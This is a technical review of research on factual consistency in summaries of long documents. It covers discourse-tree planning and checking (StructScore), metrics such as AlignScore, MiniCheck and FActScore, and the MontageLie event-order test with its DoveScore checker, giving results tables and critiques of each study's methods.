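Two later systems by overlapping teams express discourse in words instead of multipliers. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is about summaries of research papers for general readers. These summaries often explain difficult points, and one compares the cerebellum to a coach who watches a move and gives tips for the next one.

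An RST parser first finds such explanations in human-written summaries. For each one, GPT-4o writes a question that the explanation answers, for example how the cerebellum uses feedback to time a movement. The questions form a plan, and Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, learns to use it. In Plan-Input, one copy of the model writes the plan, and another receives it with the paper. In Plan-Output, a single model writes the plan and then the summary.

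Liu and colleagues compared these discourse-based plans with those of Blueprint, which also plans with questions but takes them from names and phrases instead of RST. About 82% of Blueprint's questions were "what" or "who" questions, while 66% of those in the discourse-based plans were "how" or "why" questions. The question-based checkers FEQA and QAGS share Blueprint's bias towards names, which is one reason they miss false causes.

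*Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) needs no training. It splits long sources into passages and retrieves the ten that best match the task. A language model then writes an RST tree for each passage, a list of relations between the passages and a plan, and all of these go into the prompt for the final text. In the paper's example, one passage reports 12% fewer cases of flu with vitamin D, and another finds no significant effect overall. The first result applies only under certain conditions, such as in adults with a deficiency during winter. A system that does not connect the passages may leave out these conditions and conclude that vitamin D prevents flu.

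Both studies report SummaC scores on SciNews, a dataset of scientific papers with news-style summaries.

| System | Uses RST | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned without a plan | no | 64.1 |
| Blueprint (Mistral 7B) | no | 72.4 |
| Plan-Input (Mistral 7B) | yes | 72.4 |
| Llama 70B with ordinary retrieval | no | 60.4 |
| Disco-RAG (Llama 70B) | yes | 69.5 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned without discourse | no | 66.8 |
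| Llama 70B, fine-tuned with discourse | yes | 74.0 |

For Mistral, almost all of the gain came from having a plan. Plan-Input led Blueprint by only 0.05 points before rounding, by an equally small margin on a second dataset, and by about one point on eLife. RST made more difference on VeriScore, where Plan-Input scored 0.71 on SciNews and Blueprint 0.62. But VeriScore checks claims against outside sources, so it measures factuality rather than consistency. The human summaries had the best VeriScore (0.81) and a SummaC score of only 45, presumably because their writers added true background that the papers do not contain.

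Plan-Input also has a better experimental control than RST-LoRA. Its VeriScore on SciNews was 0.47 or 0.48 when the questions came from randomly chosen units of the reference summaries, and 0.49 when they came from non-explanatory units. All three scores are below the 0.56 of the model without a plan, so the choice of units affected the truth of the claims. The study does not report SummaC scores for these versions.

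Disco-RAG's results are harder to attribute. On 15 SciNews articles, three raters gave it 2.53 out of 3 for faithfulness, compared with 1.67 for ordinary retrieval and 2.88 for human summaries. But the comparison changes several things at once, because Disco-RAG adds trees, relations between passages and a plan. Liu and colleagues separated these only on Loong, a question-answering test with long documents:

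| Version | Judge's score on Loong |
|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 49.3 |
| Ordinary retrieval with a general plan | 50.6 to 51.4 |
| Disco-RAG without trees | 56.2 |
| Disco-RAG with some relation names in the trees shuffled | 55.5 |
| Disco-RAG with some nuclei and satellites exchanged | 55.2 |
| Complete Disco-RAG | 62.1 |

A general plan helped little, and partly wrong trees were slightly worse than no trees. These results are the most direct evidence in any of these studies that a model uses the content of the trees. But the researchers ran each setting only once, and the judge scored answers to questions, not the consistency of summaries.

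### Methods without discourse

Consistency can also improve without discourse information. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) select from a pool of candidates, as Co-opNet does, but score them by minimum Bayes risk, which prefers the candidate that agrees best with many other samples from the same model. If most samples date an event to 2019 and one dates it to 2021, the method rejects the one that gives 2021. It cannot correct an error that the model makes nearly every time.

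Their system, ConSUM, compares 16 candidates with 64 further samples and adds a check against the source:

consensus = average agreement of the candidate with the 64 samples

total = 0.75 × consensus + 0.25 × consistency with the source

An entailment-based measure scores the agreement, and the system puts both parts on the same scale before adding them. For three older models on CNN/DailyMail, the combined score raised the average result on FIZZ, a checker based on atomic facts, from 39.4 to 52.4, but selecting by the source check alone raised it to 55.8. The source check alone was also slightly better on XSum.

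Human readers saw hardly any difference. On 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, they gave the combined method 4.87 out of 5 for consistency, the model's ordinary output 4.79 and selection by consensus alone 4.74. The summaries were already good, which left little room for improvement. These ratings can't be used to compare ConSUM with RST-LoRA, which was rated on book chapters and had a starting score of 2.50.

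Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, change the summarisation model itself. The model writes two similar summaries of each source, and the researchers score both with two automatic measures, SummaC and one that compares sentence meanings. They discard the pair if the measures disagree about which summary is better, which happened in 27% to 37% of cases. They then train the model to make the preferred summary more probable relative to the other.

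On XSum, this raised BART's AlignScore (another automatic measure of consistency) from 61.9 to 86.6. With both measures but no filter, the score reached only 78.5. Newer models gained much less. A small LLaMA model rose from 86.1 to 88.7, and a small DeepSeek model from 82.5 to 83.2. When asked to judge overall quality, ChatGPT usually preferred the summaries produced before this training. Ye and colleagues found that the new summaries left out details to reduce the risk of error. This improves a summary's scores on the usual measures, but the lost details can include conditions. They also used ChatGPT to count error types, with categories for nouns, predicates and quantities but none for wrong links between statements.

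A more targeted method trains against the particular words that are wrong. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, collected about 112,000 summaries from four small language models and had GPT-4o mark the unsupported spans. In one summary of a chat, for instance, Robert helps a friend by providing a shop's address, when in fact he asks the friend for it. Of three ways to train on these labels, unlikelihood training worked best. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, the penalties are:

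for each token of a faithful summary: −(1 − ε) × log p

for each marked token in an unfaithful summary: −ε × log (1 − p)

The weight ε (epsilon) determines how much the errors count. Before weighting, a marked token adds 2.30 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.11 if the probability was 0.1, so training penalises confident errors more heavily. The method depends on GPT-4o being able to locate errors in the summary. It could mark a false "because", but a dropped condition leaves no wrong word to mark, so GPT-4o would have to treat the whole sentence as unsupported.

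## StructScore: using discourse trees to check summaries of long documents

Discourse trees can also help to check a summary after a model has written it. Zhong and Litman built StructScore for long documents, which most checkers have to process in pieces. StructScore adjusts an existing checker's scores using the shape of discourse trees, but not the relations named in them. It made two checkers better at ranking summaries of scientific papers. The improvement did not extend to every kind of text, and in a later test that included summaries by newer models, StructScore made both checkers it was applied to less accurate.

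### How checkers divide a long source

The entailment models in many checkers accept only a few hundred words at a time, so the checkers cut the source into chunks and compare each chunk with each sentence of the summary.

SummaC uses the smallest pieces, single sentences. It scores pairs of one source sentence and one summary sentence (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025, *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*). The SummaC-ZS version averages these scores without further training, while SummaC-Conv combines them with a trained layer.

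AlignScore uses chunks of about 350 tokens that end at sentence boundaries. For each summary sentence it keeps the highest score from any chunk, and then it averages over the sentences:

summary score = average over summary sentences of (highest score over all chunks)

MiniCheck also keeps the highest score across chunks, using chunks of 500 tokens. It was designed for short statements, and when Zhong and Litman gave it whole summaries, its average AUC on five datasets was only 56%, compared with 68% when they scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. "MiniCheck" below means this sentence-by-sentence version.

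Here is an invented example with a summary of two sentences and a source of three chunks:

| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sentence B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The summary scores (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.65.

Taking the highest score works well if one chunk contains all the evidence. But suppose a long report on the drug trial describes the pain relief in its first chunk and the age limit in its tenth. The faulty summary "The drug reduced pain" can get a high score from the first chunk, and the tenth cannot lower it. The correct summary, "The drug reduced pain only in patients under 50", may get a low score from both, because neither chunk supports the whole sentence.

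Averaging can also hide a single error, as it does in DAE. If one sentence of a 15-sentence summary scores 0 and the others score 1, the summary still gets 0.93. Some checkers use the lowest sentence score instead, but then one mistaken low score determines the result.

Fixed chunks can also separate sentences that belong together. In a US government report on ship safety, one sentence says that the investigators reviewed a sample of 12 safety plans, and the next begins to explain how they chose it. The usual chunking separates these two sentences.

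### Three scores from a tree

Zhong and Litman first examined where errors occur in the discourse trees of summaries. They used 293 pairs of documents and summaries. The documents were scientific papers from arXiv and US government reports from GovReport, and two pretrained models, BART and Pegasus, had generated the summaries. Human annotators had labelled 3,138 summary sentences with the error types from FRANK, and 320 of the sentences, about 10%, contained an error.

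Zhong and Litman used an automatic parser to build an RST tree for each summary. They then calculated three scores for every unit, all based on earlier work by Ono and colleagues and by Marcu. In the tree for the drug sentence, for example, the root is a Contrast between unit 1 and the pair of units 2 and 3. Counting from the bottom, units 2 and 3 are on level 1, unit 1 is on level 2 and the root is on level 3.

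- The **Ono penalty** is the number of satellites on the path from the root to the unit.
- The **depth score** is the highest level that the unit reaches when each nucleus moves up to represent the larger span it belongs to. Despite the name, a high depth score means that the unit is close to the root.
- The **promotion score** is the number of levels the unit rises on the way.

| Unit | Ono penalty | Depth score | Promotion score |
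|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the drug reduced pain | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, only in patients under 50 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, older patients stopped taking it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Units 1 and 2 both reach the root, but unit 2 starts lower and so has a higher promotion score. Unit 3 is a satellite and does not rise. A sentence with several units gets the highest value among them. Zhong and Litman also divided each score by the maximum depth of the tree to make summaries of different lengths comparable.

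They used t-tests to compare sentences with and without errors. The t value is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the uncertainty of that difference. A negative t value here means that sentences with errors scored lower on average. The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

| Score | t | p | t, normalised | p, normalised |
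|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ono penalty | 1.6 | 0.11 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Depth score | −9.1 | below 0.0001 | −8.9 | below 0.0001 |
| Promotion score | −0.8 | 0.41 | −0.3 | 0.76 |

(Their breakdown by error type gives −8.2 and −9.1 for the two depth scores, which does not change the conclusion.)

Only the depth score showed a strong difference. Sentences with errors tended to be further from the root of the tree, where the content is less central. Zhong and Litman had suspected something like this, because people retelling a story remember the main events better than the details. The difference was large for discourse link errors (t = −6.0 for the normalised score), though there were only 35 of them. There was no difference for the nine coreference errors (t = −0.2).

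The tests treat all the sentences as independent, although many come from the same summary. They also combine two kinds of document whose summaries differ in length, at about six sentences for arXiv and 15 for GovReport. If one kind had both deeper trees and more errors, that alone could produce part of the difference.

The parser may also contribute to the difference. It had to place every sentence in the tree, including garbled ones, and the difference was largest for grammatical errors (t = −6.7). The parser may have put some of these sentences low in the tree because it could not connect them to anything. Zhong and Litman acknowledge that their results depend on the parser's output, which can be poor for long documents and unfamiliar kinds of text.

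### Do errors occur in complex sentences?

Zhong and Litman also conclude that errors are more common in complex sentences, meaning those with several discourse units. The table shows how the sentences were distributed. A split sentence also has several units, but the parser assigned them to two different subtrees.

| Sentences with | Number | One unit | Several units | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
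| No error | 2,818 | 23% | 69% | 8% |
| Coreference error | 9 | 0% | 89% | 11% |
| Circumstance error | 13 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| Entity error | 117 | 10% | 79% | 11% |
| Out-of-article error | 48 | 13% | 72% | 15% |
| Predicate error | 15 | 13% | 67% | 20% |
| Grammatical error | 83 | 28% | 66% | 6% |
| Discourse link error | 35 | 23% | 63% | 14% |

Weighted by sentence counts, 73% of the sentences with errors have several units, compared with 69% of those without errors, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The high percentages for coreference and circumstance errors come from small samples, 8 of 9 and 11 of 13 sentences respectively.

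The claim has more support if split sentences also count as complex, because about 7% of one-unit sentences then contain an error, compared with 11% of complex ones. But longer sentences contain more statements that could be wrong. If every unit had a 7% chance of an error, a sentence with two units would contain one about 14% of the time, which is more than the observed 11%. Without grammatical errors, the rates are 4% and 9%, and two units with a 4% risk each would give about 8%. Length could therefore explain the whole pattern. Zhong and Litman did not compare sentences of equal length, which would have tested this.

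Discourse link errors do not fit the claim even without this correction. Of the sentences with these errors, 23% have only one unit, the same share as among sentences without errors. In those eight sentences, the false link was presumably to a neighbouring sentence, so the sentence's own complexity did not indicate the error.

### Re-weighting the sentence scores

StructScore turns both findings into corrections. The first lowers the score of a sentence that is further from the root than the average sentence in its summary:

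adjusted score = score ^ (1 + mean depth score − sentence's depth score)

Suppose a checker gives a sentence a score of 0.8, the sentence's normalised depth score is 0.3 and the mean normalised depth score for the summary is 0.5. The exponent is 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, which lowers the sentence's score to about 0.77 (0.8 to the power of 1.2). If the sentence's depth score were 0.7 instead, the exponent would be 0.8 and the score would rise from 0.8 to about 0.84.

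The second correction lowers the scores of complex sentences:

final score = adjusted score ^ (1 + α × height of the sentence's subtree)

A sentence with one unit has a height of 0, so its score stays the same. (The hyphen in "height-subtree" looks like a minus sign in the printed formula, but Zhong and Litman describe a single quantity.) They set α to 1 after trying different values on a separate part of their data, but they do not state how they scale the height, and the scaling strongly affects the score. If the height is the number of levels, the example sentence's score drops from 0.77 to 0.59 with a height of 1 and to 0.45 with a height of 2. If StructScore divides the height by the depth of the summary's tree, and that depth is 10, a height of 2 only lowers the score to 0.73.

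With unscaled heights, a well-supported complex sentence could score lower than a doubtful simple one. The summary's average would then depend heavily on how complex its sentences are.

Zhong and Litman tested the corrections separately. The table shows the AUC in per cent.

| Correction | MiniCheck, GovReport | MiniCheck, arXiv | AlignScore, GovReport | AlignScore, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 77.5 |
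| Depth score only | 83.7 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 77.7 |
| Subtree height only | 84.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 | 81.2 |
| Both | 84.8 | 79.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 |

The depth score had much stronger statistical support than subtree height, but subtree height produced most of the improvement. Since height increases with sentence length, a correction based on the number of words might have worked as well, but the study did not test one.

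Neither correction can fix the checker's high-confidence errors. In the example, a false sentence with a score of 0.99 still has 0.99 after the first correction. The formulas also treat a cause and an elaboration alike, because StructScore ignores the names of the relations. Zhong and Litman mention this limitation and suggest using the relations in future work.

### Cutting the source along its tree

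The other part of StructScore changes how the source is divided into chunks, by parsing it and cutting it where the discourse tree branches. In one of Zhong and Litman's examples, a document has 688 discourse units, and the root of the tree joins units 1–648 to units 649–688. Level 1 cuts the document into these two segments. Level 2 cuts again at the next branches, so the first segment becomes units 1–325 and 326–648. If the parser fails, StructScore groups sentences by the document's paragraphs instead.

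Many of these segments are still too long for the checker, so StructScore divides them into ordinary chunks. At level 1, the tree therefore determines only one boundary, and most of the others depend on length. In the report on ship safety, that one boundary was enough to keep the two sentences about the sample together.

Part of the argument for this method is doubtful. Zhong and Litman found that the average distance between points in a tree was larger for long documents. They took this as a sign of more branching because they assumed that chain-like structures have shorter distances. In fact, chains have longer average distances than branching structures of the same size. Four points in a row are 1.67 steps apart on average, compared with 1.5 for a central point joined to three others. Long documents also have more units, which increases the distances whatever the shape of the tree.

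Still, keeping related text together seems to help, and it may not require RST. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, ran the larger Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on eight datasets. Its balanced accuracy (50% for guessing) averaged 59.6% with fixed chunks and 63.3% with natural boundaries, such as the sections of a paper or the separate articles in a news collection. On arXiv papers, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 62.3%. Three of the datasets had no such boundaries and the model received the whole source, so part of the average gain came from not cutting at all. Zhong and Litman did not compare their tree-based cuts with section boundaries.

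### Where StructScore helped and where it failed

The next table gives the AUC in per cent for four kinds of long document. ChemSumm contains chemistry papers, and the legal documents are Canadian court opinions. "Cut" means cutting the source at level 1.

| Checker | arXiv | GovReport | ChemSumm | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 77.46 | 87.02 | 61.03 | 73.52 |
| AlignScore, re-weighted | 81.15 | 87.29 | 60.55 | 76.57 |
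| AlignScore, cut | 79.47 | 86.74 | 64.15 | 59.43 |
| AlignScore, both | 82.78 | 86.04 | 64.47 | 59.81 |
| MiniCheck | 78.66 | 83.24 | 59.74 | 61.14 |
| MiniCheck, re-weighted | 79.38 | 84.75 | 60.06 | 59.81 |
| MiniCheck, cut | 85.22 | 87.50 | 63.59 | 68.95 |
| MiniCheck, both | 86.32 | 88.05 | 63.11 | 72.57 |
| GPT-4o | 67.78 | 86.81 | 61.53 | 67.71 |

On arXiv, cutting raised MiniCheck's AUC by 6.6 points, while re-weighting raised it by only 0.7. AlignScore gained more from re-weighting (3.7 points) than from cutting (2.0). Chunk size may be one reason for the difference. StructScore divides long segments into chunks of 350 tokens, the size AlignScore already uses, but MiniCheck normally uses 500. If Zhong and Litman used the smaller size for MiniCheck too, part of its gain from cutting may come from the smaller chunks rather than the tree.

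The arXiv and GovReport results also come from the same collection of summaries that Zhong and Litman had searched for patterns of error. They set aside a fifth of the collection for tuning, but they had already used the annotated sentences to choose which features to include. The legal summaries are a more independent test, and there the results conflict. Cutting lowered AlignScore's AUC by 14 points and raised MiniCheck's by 8. Such large swings are unsurprising with only 50 legal summaries.

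The clearest failure was on Multi-News, where each source is several news articles joined together. The parser could not process these sources whole, so Zhong and Litman had to separate the articles first. Cutting up the sources lowered MiniCheck's AUC from 58% to 45%, and adding re-weighting lowered it to 38%. At that level, the checker usually scores an inconsistent summary higher than a consistent one. On XSum, re-weighting made almost no difference, as expected for single-sentence summaries.

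These losses offset much of the gain. MiniCheck averaged 68.0% alone, 68.4% with cutting and 67.3% with both methods across Multi-News, meeting transcripts and the first three columns of the table.

The best StructScore variants beat GPT-4o on all four kinds of document in the table, by a wide margin on arXiv. GPT-4o did better on a set of medical papers from PubMed. The comparison put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because it had to answer yes or no for each sentence without giving reasons, and the share of yes answers became the summary's score. A summary with six sentences can have only seven possible scores, and ties count as half in the AUC. The other checkers gave finer scores and so had fewer ties.

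### A second test with newer summaries

*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) later compared 11 checkers on four collections of long documents, using a newer version of GPT-4o and allowing longer answers. On arXiv, GPT-4o had an AUC of 79.0%, and MiniCheck with StructScore had 82.6%. MiniCheck with StructScore therefore led by 3.6 points, down from 18.5 in the first study.

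The table shows some of the results. DiverSumm here consists of the arXiv and GovReport summaries. UniSumEval includes summaries by older models, open language models and closed ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1). The last column gives the Pearson correlation with human scores for the closed models' summaries alone.

| Checker | DiverSumm, AUC | UniSumEval, AUC | Closed models, correlation |
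|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 88.1% | 57.3% | −0.02 |
| MiniCheck with StructScore | 91.2% | 54.9% | 0.00 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 61.9% | 69.6% | 0.01 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck with StructScore | 89.7% | 59.0% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 69.7% | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.1% | 71.2% | 0.14 |

StructScore made little difference to Bespoke-MiniCheck's AUC on either kind of document in DiverSumm, which went from 74.8% to 79.1% on arXiv and from 79.6% to 77.0% on GovReport. When the two kinds were pooled, the AUC rose by 28 points, so almost all of that gain must come from pairs with one arXiv summary and one GovReport summary. GovReport summaries are longer and so more likely to contain at least one error, and a checker can do well on these pairs just by giving GovReport summaries lower scores. FRANK's pooled correlations were misleading for a similar reason. The smaller MiniCheck had real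 but modest gains on each kind separately, of 5.4 points on arXiv and 3.2 on GovReport.

On UniSumEval, StructScore lowered the AUC of both checkers, Bespoke-MiniCheck's by more than 10 points. For the closed models' summaries, only Gemini's scores had a statistically significant correlation with the human scores, and it was weak. These summaries contain fewer errors, which leaves less variation for any checker to detect. Zhong and Litman also found that the remaining errors often look plausible and that detecting them requires an understanding of the wider context. One summary of a science-fiction story said that the medical staff knew about the danger of contagious diseases from the beginning and did not have to be warned later. According to Zhong and Litman, the staff did not know at first. None of the checkers detected the error, which the annotators had labelled an entity error although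 it concerns the order of events.

The second study also reports how many errors three checkers found in DiverSumm, broken down by error type. FineSurE is Song and colleagues' language-model judge. The last column is calculated from the reported detection rates.

| Checker | Sentences flagged, of 3,143 | Link errors found, of 35 | Coreference errors found, of 9 | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
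| AlignScore | 1,388 | 32 | 5 | 18% |
| FineSurE | 1,312 | 26 | 9 | 22% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck with StructScore | 1,082 | 28 | 8 | 24% |

AlignScore, which does not use a tree, found the most link errors but also flagged 44% of all sentences. The version with StructScore raised fewer false alarms, yet about three quarters of its flags were still wrong according to the annotators. Because the three checkers use different models, the figures do not show what the trees contributed. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Of the 200 sentences that the checkers most often misjudged, the annotators had marked 177 as free of errors, but Zhong and Litman re-examined them and found that many of these labels were mistaken, including one for a sentence that breaks off in the middle.

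They also tried two checkers based on atomic facts, which mostly did no better than MiniCheck. Language-model judges still outperformed both on UniSumEval.

### When the wording or the order changes

A reliable checker should give a summary the same score after a change that leaves its meaning intact. Mujahid and colleagues tested six checkers this way on human-written summaries of science-fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways, for example by paraphrasing it, shortening it or adding negations that should cancel out. For most tests, the checkers compared each summary sentence with the most similar source sentences and their neighbours.

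The table shows average scores for the summaries of court judgments.

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores clearly changed with the wording. AlignScore scores were also lower for the shortened versions, both here and for the stories (0.11 instead of 0.18). This is a problem for research on compression, because a checker that scores concise writing lower can make shortening look more harmful than it is.

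The results for negation are much less reliable. Mujahid and colleagues interpret the drop as a weakness of the checkers, but GPT-4o often changed the meaning of the summaries it rewrote. For example, it changed a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not. An entailment model classified 56% of the sentences in the negated legal summaries as contradicting the original, compared with 0.4% for the paraphrases. Mujahid and colleagues point out that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But no human checked the rewritten summaries, so many of Bespoke-MiniCheck's lower scores may have been correct.

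They also varied how much of the source the checkers received. Adding the two sentences on each side of the retrieved one raised AlignScore's average for the court judgments from 0.36 to 0.64, while SummaC-Conv's stayed almost the same (0.33 and 0.34). SummaC compares single sentences, so it benefits little from context. For the judgments and the stories, the checkers tended to give lower scores to general statements that resembled many parts of the source. Such statements condense evidence from several places, and no single passage fully supports them. These summaries had no human labels, so a higher score is not necessarily more accurate.

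*LongSumEval* (2026) proposes checking long summaries with questions. The answers indicate whether the summary covers the important content and whether its statements agree with the source. The summariser uses this feedback to revise its text. Like older question-based checkers, its ability to detect a false causal claim will depend on whether its questions cover causes.

Language models with a large context window can process the whole source without chunking, but their judgements can depend on the order of the material. Wan and colleagues reordered the documents or sections in each source so that those most similar to the summary came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy changed by 2.4 to 7.8 points, depending on the dataset. The largest change was in a test of only 90 summaries from Multi-News, where the original order of the articles is random and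 should not matter.

Wan and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each document separately and keeping the highest score. This was almost as accurate as giving GPT-4o the full source (63.3% versus 64.1%). The order of the documents cannot affect the result, so the method also cannot use that order to detect when a summary has reversed two events from different parts of the source.

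## MontageLie: true statements in a false order

A summary can describe every event correctly but in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from such summaries. Checkers that verify one statement at a time did little better than guessing, and the best language model that judged whole summaries reached an AUC of only 64%. But the models were small and the researchers introduced the errors deliberately, so the result is better evidence about the checking method than about how often summarisers misorder events.

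### How checking by atomic facts works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, chose atomic facts instead of whole sentences as the unit to check, because many sentences are partly right. In biographies written by ChatGPT, a sentence contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts.
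2. For each fact, a program retrieves passages from a trusted source, and a language model decides whether they support it.
3. The score is the share of facts with support.

FActScore = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. Human annotators checked what three systems of the time had written about 183 people. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version with an error rate below 2%. The same score measures a summary's factual consistency if the source is the document being summarised.

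*OpenFActScore* (2025) also notes that the method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that statements in the source do not conflict or overlap. The method also does not penalise omissions. A summary that says "The drug reduced pain" but leaves out the source's age limit can count as one supported fact and score 100%.

The order of the facts makes no difference to the score either, because the score depends only on two counts. Take four invented events:

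1. A fire damaged a factory.
2. The owner dismissed the manager.
3. The workers went on strike.
4. The factory closed.

In this order, the strike looks like a response to the dismissal. If a summary starts with the strike and then mentions the fire, a reader may suspect that the strikers set the fire. Both versions contain the same four facts, all supported by the source, so both score 4/4. A checker that made no mistakes would give every true summary the same score as its shuffled version, and the AUC would be exactly 50%.

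Keeping linking phrases such as "after the strike" as separate facts would not help here, because the order of the sentences alone suggests the link.

### How MontageLie was made

Zheng and colleagues started with 637 summaries from BookSum and 666 from SummScreen, a collection of television transcripts with human-written recaps. The 1,303 source texts average about 4,200 words and their summaries 259 words, a compression ratio of about 16. For each summary, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, listed the events in chronological order. A program then shuffled each list to four degrees of disorder, and GPT-4o-mini turned each shuffled list into fluent text.

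The measure of disorder counts inversions, which are pairs of events in reversed order. For n events, it is

disorder = inversions ÷ (n × (n − 1) ÷ 2)

The divisor is the number of pairs of events, which is 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 for four events. Moving the strike to the front of the factory story gives the order 3, 1, 2, 4. The strike now comes before both the fire and the dismissal, so there are two inversions and the disorder is 2/6, or 0.33.

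| New order | Inversions | Disorder | Difficulty in MontageLie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1 | 0.17 | just outside "extreme" (0.05–0.15) |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.33 | hard (0.30–0.40) |
| 4, 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 0.83 | easy (0.80–0.90) |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 1.00 | not used |

The medium level covers 0.55 to 0.65, a range that no ordering of four events can produce. A lie with less disorder is harder to detect because it stays closer to the true story. With ten events, a lie at the extreme level reverses only three to six of the 45 pairs of events.

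When GPT-4o-mini received a whole shuffled list of events, it often failed to keep the order. Zheng and colleagues therefore had it add one event at a time and told it that each new event happened after the text so far. They also had it reword every true summary and every lie using a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, without changing the meaning. The judges gave the original and reworded versions similar scores, so the change in technique did not mislead them much.

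Two annotators, one of them from the research team, checked 200 lies and 200 paraphrases. At every level of difficulty, at least 96% of the lies differed in meaning from the true summary, at least 98% kept the events unchanged, and at least 94% read smoothly. At least 98% of the paraphrases kept the meaning. However, only one person judged most of the texts. On the five items that both annotators labelled, they agreed completely about meaning and events in the lies, but only 87.5% of the time about smoothness.

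### Why finer splitting did worse

The table gives the AUC in per cent. The last row is DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own checker.

| Checker | What it judges | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (with GPT-4o-mini) | atomic facts | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| SummaC-ZS | sentences | 51.13 | 51.69 | 51.96 | 51.70 | 51.62 |
| ROUGE-1 | shared words | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
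| AlignScore | sentences | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | whole summary | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | whole summary | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore (with GPT-4o-mini) | facts and their order | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore's result is almost exactly the 50% that its formula implies. The same model scored 13.8 points higher when it rated the consistency of the whole summary from 1 to 5. In FActScore, the model checks each fact separately, so it never compares the order of two events in the summary with their order in the source. The whole-summary rating may underestimate the model's ability, because a five-point scale produces many ties.

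Zheng and colleagues suggest that SummaC and AlignScore scored higher than FActScore because they check sentences, which can contain two events and the link between them. But ROUGE-1 ignores word order and still reached 54%, so the true summaries and the lies must also differ in wording. This may be because people wrote the original summaries and GPT-4o-mini wrote the lies.

AlignScore's AUC was about the same on easy and extreme lies, so it may have benefited from such differences too. A checker that detects false order should do better when more events are out of place, as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B did. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters stayed close to 50% at every level.

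### DoveScore: adding a check of the order

DoveScore keeps atomic facts but divides them into two kinds. Descriptive facts hold regardless of time, such as "octopuses have three hearts", while event facts have a place in a sequence. A language model checks each fact against the source. It then sorts the supported events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the summary. The formula combines four numbers:

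- E is the share of event facts that the source supports.
- D is the share of descriptive facts that it supports.
- O is the order score, which is 1 minus the disorder between the two sorted lists.
- α (alpha) is the number of event facts divided by the number of all facts.

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

In Zheng and colleagues' example, Mike hits Amy, the two break up, and Amy later goes to the cinema with John. The false summary describes Amy as a beautiful girl and puts the cinema trip first, as if it had led Mike to hit her. The source supports all four facts, so E and D are both 1. Two of the three pairs of events are reversed, so O is 1/3. Three of the four facts are events, so the overall score is 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5. FActScore would give this summary a score of 1.

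DoveScore's average AUC was 14.8 points higher than FActScore's with the same model, and 8.6 points higher than AlignScore's. But it was only one point higher than that of a direct rating by GPT-4o-mini, and slightly lower on extreme lies. This is probably because, under DoveScore's formula, an extreme lie reduces the order score by just 0.05 to 0.15, and a true summary can lose as much if the model wrongly rejects one or two of its facts. A practical advantage of DoveScore is that its sorted lists show which events are out of place.

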